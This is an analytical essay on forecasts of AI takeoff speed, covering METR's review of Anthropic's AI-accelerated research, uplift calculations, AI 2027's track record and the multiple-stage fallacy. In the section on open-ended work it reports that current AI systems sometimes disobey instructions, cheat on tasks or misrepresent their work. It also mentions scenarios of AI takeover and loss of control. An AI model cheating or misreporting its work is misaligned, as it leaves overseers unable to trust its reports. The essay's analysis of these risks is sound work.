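Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

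Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not the reasons for the 80 percent figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for a fast takeoff, but outsiders can't check it either. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

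METR had some independence from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

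An earlier disagreement shows how much a summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

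### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speedup at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, making two in total. If compute still contributes one, software progress must triple to three units to double the total to four. Cotra estimates that a true doubling requires software progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

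Better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of software progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the uplift may now be about tenfold, but calls the figure very uncertain.

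Cotra compares tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, with thinking and reading sped up as much as coding. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten. Hiring probably could not have achieved the same speedup, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The result depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused and how much labour matters. Repeating the calculation with other values, and leaving out the final adjustment for harder ideas, gives these uplifts:

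| AI multiplies overall progress by | Labour counts for two thirds | Labour counts for half | Labour counts for one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 2.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 27.0 |

All the entries assume that compute and software used to contribute equally. Labour's share of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's data is roughly one third. With that share, researchers would have to work 27 times as fast to truly double the pace, which is hard to believe. Either labour matters more than its share of spending suggests, or AI has less than doubled the pace.

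Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, close to the calculated figure. But that number comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. If AI multiplied progress by only 1.6 and labour counts for half, the staff's figure would be more than twice the uplift needed before the adjustment for harder ideas.

The acceleration is also evidence about whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the stricter version of Whitfill and Wu's model, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments. If that limit already applied at Anthropic, AI assistance could not have sped up progress much while compute grew as before. METR's result is therefore evidence that Anthropic had not reached the limit, though it could still be close. The limit could still have applied if AI reduced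 the computing power each experiment needs, or if the company moved computing power from other uses to experiments.

### Naam's objections

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve itself but doubts that this feedback loop can run away. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong, since they put it at 9 percent per index point and the requirement at 15.

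Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down, so more and more AI assistance might bring no acceleration. Cotra uses nearly the same premise, that ideas get harder to find, but starts from an acceleration that METR has already measured and concludes that the assistance must be even more powerful than it looks.

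Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published about six weeks later, weakens this argument if its central estimate is right, because progress at Anthropic has sped up, probably mainly due to AI. The report does not refute Naam's claim about the strength of the loop, since progress can run at twice its old pace without each improvement making the next one come sooner.

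### Well-specified and open-ended work

Many research tasks, such as deciding which question to study or which result matters, cannot be graded automatically. Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people have to step in when a system cannot complete a task. Misrepresenting results would be a serious weakness in an automated researcher that had to judge its own work.

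Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems that succeed on benchmarks do not always make people more productive in practice. This is a problem for any estimate of acceleration based on a benchmark index, including the public part of METR's.

Even so, AI is improving at work that is less clearly specified. In some situations, it is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed, according to Chan and colleagues. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. *TasteVal* also found that AI's research taste has been improving faster since late 2025. But a loosely specified coding task still produces a program that someone can run, whereas the value of a research direction may stay unclear for months.

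Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AIs perform especially well on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Much of AI research fits that description. For example, Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026.

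A software-driven explosion requires AI either to take over the open-ended parts of AI research or to make them less important, for example by testing so many ideas that choosing well matters less. If AI can do neither, the people who choose research directions will limit the pace, however quickly AI carries out their plans. Neither route requires AI to become good at every kind of open-ended work.

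### Which assumptions the data affect

The measurements bear mainly on assumptions about AI research and hardly at all on those about the wider economy.

| Assumption | Scenarios that need it | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research | Software explosion, *AI 2027* | Strengthened: automation is spreading quickly, but people still lead the most important work |
| AI speeds up research faster than ideas get harder to find | Software explosion, *AI 2027* | Slightly strengthened: progress has sped up, but nobody has shown that the speedup feeds on itself |
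| Software keeps improving on roughly the same chips | Software explosion, *AI 2027* | Untouched: companies kept adding chips throughout |
| Training time and tasks left to people do not cap the pace | Single system, software explosion, *AI 2027* | Slightly strengthened: METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but the details are secret |
| Slightly weaker AI is nearly as useful | Christiano | Slightly strengthened: AI that cannot do research alone already speeds it up |
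| Bottlenecks keep limiting AI research | Economic bottlenecks | Weakened, though a limit could still appear at a faster pace |
| No software loop explodes before AI has changed the economy | Christiano, economic bottlenecks, gradual disempowerment | Somewhat weakened: the loop is stronger than it was |
| Adoption takes decades even with AI's help | Normal technology, economic bottlenecks | Untouched: the data come from inside AI companies |

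These measurements support the single-system scenario less than the other fast scenarios. AI has sped up research by helping hundreds of people with many separate tasks over several generations of models, which doesn't much resemble one system suddenly crossing a threshold. The measurements also don't test the assumptions about losing control, because the pace of research doesn't show what goals future systems will have.

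Every fast scenario also assumes that companies will not deliberately slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company stop at agreed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits.

No public data show that the acceleration compounds. A pace that held steady at 1.9 times the old rate for a year would produce the same total gain as one that rose evenly from 1.5 to 2.3, and METR's interval is too wide to distinguish the two. Only the rising pace would suggest a self-reinforcing loop, though hiring or more spending on running AI could also cause it. In her subtitle, Cotra makes compounding an explicit condition of the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, which helped lead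 several forecasters to shorten their timelines.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition allows a rough check of the staff's estimate of a twelvefold uplift. For the loop to sustain itself, each index point must add 15 percent to the uplift. If AI gave no uplift at the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a twelvefold uplift meets the condition only for a model that scores at most about 18 points higher. Claude Opus 4.8 was 16 points higher, and Anthropic's best internal model in October was probably further ahead. The loop may therefore have been too weak to sustain itself even if the staff's estimate is accurate. A better test would need figures that companies rarely publish. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data on how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for automated researchers.

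## What forecasters have predicted and how they have scored

Nobody can check a prediction about takeoff until a takeoff happens. But the same forecasters also make shorter-term predictions, about test scores, revenue or the pace of research, and the dates for many of these have passed. A correct prediction supports an assumption only if people who rejected the assumption would have predicted something else.

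### Why the 2021 debate produced few bets

In September 2021, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that could be tested before the world ended, but they found almost none. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in one industry after another. Yudkowsky thought this might well happen until one system crossed a threshold and killed everyone. Astral Codex Ten observes that the two scenarios look the same until that point.

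Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win only when the catastrophe came. Christiano also guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap would greatly surprise him, so they had nothing to bet on.

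Christiano's guess looks too low for programming tools in general. Four doublings from $10 million make $160 million, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes a company statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. Yudkowsky gets little credit, because he had not predicted this revenue either.

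They disagreed more sharply about investment. Christiano expected trillions of dollars to flow into AI before any system could end the world, leaving few neglected ideas for one project to exploit. He argued that if a system could take off in a day, one built some years earlier could have taken off in a month, so the slower takeoff would have happened first. Yudkowsky replied that the first aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes at the edge of much larger fields (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

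One part of the exchange can now be partly tested. Christiano expected AI to double the pace of the whole field at some point, after which the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months), so his smooth curve could end in a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the field's pace, and said AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world.

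METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. This fits Christiano's intermediate stage better than Yudkowsky's picture, although Christiano meant the whole field, not one company.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their probabilities differed. It was whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability below 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

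Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (log₂ 2 = 1). If it did not, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' rules, which allow two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind also reached gold within the time limit. Willison notes that the company's specialised systems had won silver a year earlier but needed up to three days for some problems.

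Yudkowsky therefore won, at least by his own wording. He had given a 16 percent chance to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano explained on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he meant an AI built before the contest. By his wording, the result depends on when the companies finished their models.

Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent. He would raise it by less if the hardest problem went unsolved, which is what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the medal revealed little new ability, since a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad that spring.

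The bet tested how soon AI would reach a certain level, not how suddenly it would get there. Moving from silver to gold in a year is compatible with Christiano's view of takeoff. One commenter on the terms would have taken Yudkowsky's side "for different reasons than him", and the result supports the commenter's reasons as much as Yudkowsky's.

### Errors on both sides

In a larger test, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did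 forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how quickly language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters were further off.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since the advances they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

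Even people who follow the field closely have made forecasts that seemed too low within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. At the time, the best model could do this for tasks of about five hours. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, a rough estimate with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the January forecast much too conservative.

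Some predictions of very fast progress have failed too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might let AI complete eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Instead, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. This is evidence that progress is continuous, which is compatible with both a fast and a gradual takeoff.

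Respondents to a forecasting survey for 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo use for comparison, expected AI to score 88 percent on a standard programming benchmark by the end of the year, but it scored 81 percent. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half of the actual figure. That underestimate is some evidence against the assumption that adoption takes decades, though companies can buy AI long before they reorganise their work around it.

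### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to compare them with what happened. They have published four assessments, and the last one measures something different from the others.

| Assessment in 2026 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Average pace across the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
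| July | The same, with more data (preliminary) | About 75% |
| August | A new comparison with the scenario's predictions | About 70–90% |
| November | How much AI itself speeds up AI progress | Five months ahead |

For the first assessment, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 meant that reality was keeping pace with the scenario. At a multiplier of 0.65, developments that take a year in the scenario take about 18 months in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to group the predictions by category before averaging, which gives a score of 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 percent, a difference as large as the one the July revision made.

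The average also combines very different measures. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best score on the programming benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent.

A score of 65 percent mainly delays the scenario. The takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would still take only about two years. If everything kept running at that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

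AI's speedup of software research was one of the measures furthest behind in February. A critic of the scenario pointed out that the authors themselves estimated it at only 17 percent of the prediction, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65 percent. The authors had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

By November, a closely related quantity was ahead of *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a level the scenario reaches five months later. This does not contradict the earlier scores, because AI can fall behind the scenario on benchmarks and revenue and still speed up research more than it does in the scenario. The lead also depends on METR's estimate, and would shrink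 or disappear if the true acceleration at Anthropic were 1.3, which would not have surprised METR.

### The curve in the 2025 model

*AI 2027* based its date for the first superhuman coder partly on a model that extrapolated the length of tasks AI can complete. In 2025, a computational physicist who worked through the model's code objected that its authors had largely assumed the result.

The model started with tasks of 15 minutes, which AI could complete 80 percent of the time, and this length doubled in 4.5 months. In about 40 percent of the simulations, each further doubling then took 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings therefore take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and their total can never exceed 45 months:

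4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, task length becomes infinite in less than four years, regardless of the starting length or the length of task a superhuman coder must complete. With the starting length reduced from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date, although the median moved to 2035.

The authors justified the curve mainly by arguing that fewer new skills are needed as tasks get longer. They judged that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. The 10 percent reduction per doubling puts a number on that judgement but adds no evidence for it. The physicist doubted the judgement because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. The original model also treated the 10 percent as exact.

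Lifland accepted some of the criticism. He agreed to remove one argument for the curve and, in a later version, replaced the 10 percent figure with a range of values, but he still disagreed about method.

Later data cannot easily settle the dispute. By February 2026, task lengths had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of a curve its authors had published by mistake. The first three doublings in the calculation above take 12.2 months. An ordinary exponential that doubles every 4.07 months also doubles three times in that period, but it never becomes infinite. A year of accurate predictions is therefore almost no evidence of whether doubling times keep getting shorter, which is the assumption that matters for a fast takeoff.

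In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described this uncertainty about the shape of the curve as one of the method's huge weaknesses (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Most of the AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026 concerned the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including faster growth in task length. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That cut was a judgement about what the milestone requires,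 which the growth data do not settle.

In August, Kokotajlo applied the new method, starting from his estimate that AI made coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He expected this gain to double every five months until coding was 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. After weighing other evidence, he settled on a median of November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80 percent interval that reached 2070. The three used much the same model, so most of the two-year spread came from their judgements about its inputs.

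They had also just changed the model to include the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. METR's report appeared after this change. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the probability that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 had been less than 4 percent.

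The authors now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Roughly, this means a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

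Several calculations support the new dates. Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speedup reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extending the share of the company's research that AI has automated gives late 2027. These results are not independent, because they all draw on the recent record of a few companies, mostly Anthropic.

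The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the old model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's figure. This is a reasonable way to use a model that might be right, but the surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone was 90 percent confident in the model beforehand, and an acceleration this large had a 4 percent chance under the model and, in their view, a 30 percent chance if the model was wrong. Their confidence should then fall to about 55 percent (0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, against 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03).

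Lifland and colleagues suspect errors in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but their analysis is preliminary and inconclusive. In the typical run that matches METR's figure, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. They also infer that each point gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently increased the speedup by a larger factor than before. If so, the model may have underestimated how much a given level of ability helps with research, even if it was right about the level.

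### Where people stood in November 2026

Christiano has moved furthest from the scenario he had defended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better.

This is compatible with his old belief that progress is continuous, and with the shrinking intervals he described in 2021. But it is hard to reconcile with his expectation that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. A takeover within a year would leave no time for the four-year doubling, which casts doubt on the assumption that AI changes the economy before the software loop takes off.

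Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks today's models lack basic human learning abilities, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but could not be his video editor. However, he now thinks this matters less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that computers can check many results in AI research, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, just as they can in mathematics. AI could therefore become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs, and then discover how to build systems that learn as people do. He expects as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which would be a fast takeoff.

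The researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't cheat on and finding the data to train for it. Patel replied that machine-learning researchers already do this work without being experts in other fields. In a study he commissioned, better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. This evidence addresses Wu's point about data better than the one about measures, because predicting text well is not the same as judging which research direction is worth a year's work.

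Ege Erdil changed his mind less. In a debate that Patel published in late November, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He still expects bottlenecks to slow progress, but he is far from certain.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

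### Surveys

After the 2021 debate, forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, at 69 percent, about four points lower than before. Rafael Harth asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (strongly agreeing with Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. Astral Codex Ten reports both results. The debate contained arguments but no new measurements, so the shift shows how persuasive readers found the arguments.

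Surveys of AI researchers have much larger samples, but their best-known questions are about dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. If those answers reflect real beliefs, researchers expected adoption to take about 69 years after the technology was ready, the kind of delay that the normal-technology view assumes. But rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, and both medians had moved more than a decade closer since the survey a year earlier. The answers are also three years old, so they do not reflect anything researchers have since learned from AI that does research.

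### What a score can show

A forecast usually rests on several assumptions, and its score applies to all of them together. Suppose someone predicts that the pace of research will double in 2027 because AI will be able to do all coding by then. If AI falls short of that but helps choose experiments more than expected, the pace may double on schedule even though the stated reason was wrong. *AI 2027* may be an example, since it was behind on general progress but ahead on AI's contribution to research.

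A low score can mislead in the same way. If governments stopped frontier development next month, no superhuman researcher would arrive in 2027, but this would not show that the feedback loop was weak. The AI Futures Project excludes this case from its forecasts by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

How much a result favours one assumption over another depends on the ratio of its probabilities under each. If rapid benchmark gains were 60 percent likely under a fast-takeoff view and 50 percent likely under a gradual view, seeing them should move someone from even odds to only about 55 percent for the fast view (0.6/1.1). Most results so far favour neither view strongly, because rapid progress before full automation is compatible with both.

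The November forecasts differ more and can be checked sooner. If 2027 ends with no superhuman AI researcher and nobody has slowed development, the feedback loop may have been weaker than the AI Futures Project thought, or METR may have overestimated the acceleration that its forecast started from. Distinguishing between these explanations would require another measurement of the pace of development inside the companies.

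## When the number of assumptions is a guide to probability

No one has made that measurement yet, and counting assumptions can't replace it, though people on both sides claim that their scenario assumes less. Counting can show which of two scenarios is more probable only in a special case, which never arises between a fast and a gradual takeoff.

### When counting works

Suppose one scenario needs assumptions A and B, and a second needs A, B and C. Whenever the second comes true, the first does too, so the first is at least as probable.

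The fast and gradual scenarios compared earlier each include a pair like this. The race ending of *AI 2027* needs the same four assumptions about speed as a software-driven explosion, plus three about losing control, so it cannot be more probable than the explosion. Similarly, the economic-bottleneck view needs both of the normal-technology view's assumptions about speed, plus two more.

A fast and a gradual takeoff cannot form such a pair. If the assumptions of a gradual takeoff included everything needed for a fast one, a gradual takeoff would also be a fast one, which is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, competing theories usually overlap, and each makes some claims that the other does not. In such cases, having fewer assumptions does not guarantee that a theory is more probable.

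Leaving a claim out is also different from denying it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes this distinction in its article on Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. A "razor of silence" prefers A to "A and B", while a "razor of denial" prefers "A and not B" to "A and B". Someone who predicts only that AI will take over AI research assumes less than someone who also predicts an explosion. But predicting that no explosion will follow adds a claim too, so it takes as many claims as predicting that one will.

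### Grain

An assumption with a probability of 0.70 can be split into two with probabilities of about 0.84 each, since 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70. This doubles the count but leaves the probability of the scenario unchanged. For example, "companies have enough computing power for experiments" divides into a claim about how many chips they own and another about how large useful experiments must be. "Adoption takes decades" divides into a claim about firms and another about regulators.

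When people divide a claim into parts, they rarely give each part a high enough probability. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI alignment, gives the example of a claim with a true probability of 0.9 that someone divides into two dozen parts. Each part needs a probability of about 0.996. Someone who gives each part 0.95, which already sounds confident, ends up with 0.29 for the whole claim.

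A critic could divide a fast takeoff into many assumptions by listing 24 research tasks that AI must learn to do. A gradual takeoff is just as easy to divide, because one that lasts 20 years needs 20 years in a row without an intelligence explosion. If the chance of avoiding one is 99 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for all 20 years is 82 percent. At 97 percent each year, it is only 54 percent. Few people could say which yearly figure is right for 2041. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same trick to show how misleading it is. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving all 100 years.

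The number of assumptions also depends on what we count. Sober's *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (2002) gives the example of psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own benefit. Egoism is simpler if we count basic motives, since it needs one kind where its rival needs two. But it must also assume that people help others because they believe they will gain from it, so its rival is simpler if we count beliefs. Similarly, a software-driven explosion has one main mechanism while the bottleneck view has several separate ones, but the explosion's mechanism works only if several conditions hold at once.

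### Dependence

Five independent assumptions with a probability of 0.70 each have a joint probability of 0.70⁵, or about 0.17. Now suppose that they share a cause, which has a probability of 0.6. If the cause is present, each assumption has a probability of 0.95, and if it is absent, each has 0.325. Every assumption still has an overall probability of 0.70 (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325), but the joint probability is much higher:

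0.6 × 0.95⁵ + 0.4 × 0.325⁵ ≈ 0.47

The increase occurs because each assumption that turns out to be true makes the shared cause more likely, which raises the probability of the next assumption. If each earlier assumption is true, the five probabilities are, in order, 0.70, 0.83, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94. Someone who used 0.70 at every step would underestimate the probability that all five are true by almost two thirds.

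A fast takeoff might have a shared cause of this kind if computers can check most results in AI research. That would make the research easier to automate and might also help AI learn more from each experiment. A gradual takeoff might have a shared cause too, if most useful knowledge comes from slow contact with the physical world and with customers. Adoption would then be slow, and research bottlenecks would be hard to avoid.

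One assumption can also make another less likely. Two assumptions at 0.70 have a joint probability of 0.49 if they are independent, but it can be as low as 0.40 if they conflict. Christiano's scenario needs firms and regulators to accept AI within a few years, without the software loop exploding in that time. AI good enough to persuade cautious regulators would probably be good at AI research as well, so the first condition makes the second less likely. The software explosion scenario has a similar conflict, because millions of automated researchers would need chips that their experiments also need.

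If five assumptions each have a probability of 0.70, their joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.70, depending on how they are connected. Adding or removing one assumption would usually make a far smaller difference.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost any outcome look improbable. A forecaster lists the stages leading to it, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny number.

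Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump had to get through six stages, from a crowded "free-for-all" to the party convention, and Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016), as he explained in a passage reposted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015).

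By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, he had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chances at 74 percent, and he won the nomination.

Yudkowsky describes three errors behind such forecasts. Forecasters should judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, but they find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. For example, a candidate who had won four stages was clearly stronger than Silver had thought in August. Forecasters also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, though Yudkowsky doubts that this mattered much in Trump's case. Finally, they avoid assigning probabilities close to 1, so adding stages always lowers the final estimate.

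The low starting estimate may not have been the main mistake, according to the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy*. In a passage quoted on the discussion page *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver later wrote that 2 percent was too low but 10 or 15 percent would have been reasonable. Fortune (2016) reports that he was still giving Trump only 12 or 13 percent in early January. If 12 percent was right at the start and the markets' 74 percent was right in March, Trump had about a 16 percent chance (0.12/0.74) of passing the first four stages. His nomination could therefore have been unlikely in August and likely by March. One surprising result also cannot refute a low estimate, since events with a 2 percent chance happen one time in fifty.

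Long chains often fail, and multiplying conditional probabilities is the correct way to calculate how often. If each of five stages has a 90 percent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, all five succeed only 59 percent of the time. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's stage-by-stage estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other route nearly as likely as the one he had described. He pointed out that people routinely use the method to estimate what share of potential customers will complete every step to a purchase, and that it works better than guessing the overall share. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament,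 who recalled that its top forecasters used the method constantly.

A company forecasting customer behaviour can count how many earlier customers gave up at each step, but takeoff forecasters have no record of earlier takeoffs. Dividing a takeoff into stages can still show where people disagree, but multiplying the stages' probabilities gives a result only as reliable as the judgements behind them.

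A 2023 forecast shows how hard those judgements are even for people who know about the fallacy. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043. They multiplied conditional probabilities ranging from 16 to 95 percent and got 0.4 percent. Their forecast is about when such AI will arrive, but a forecast of takeoff speed could go wrong in the same ways.

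One critic questioned the paper's estimate of a 62 percent chance that events such as wars or new regulations would derail progress. If the technical steps were as unlikely as estimated, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving little time for anything to derail it.

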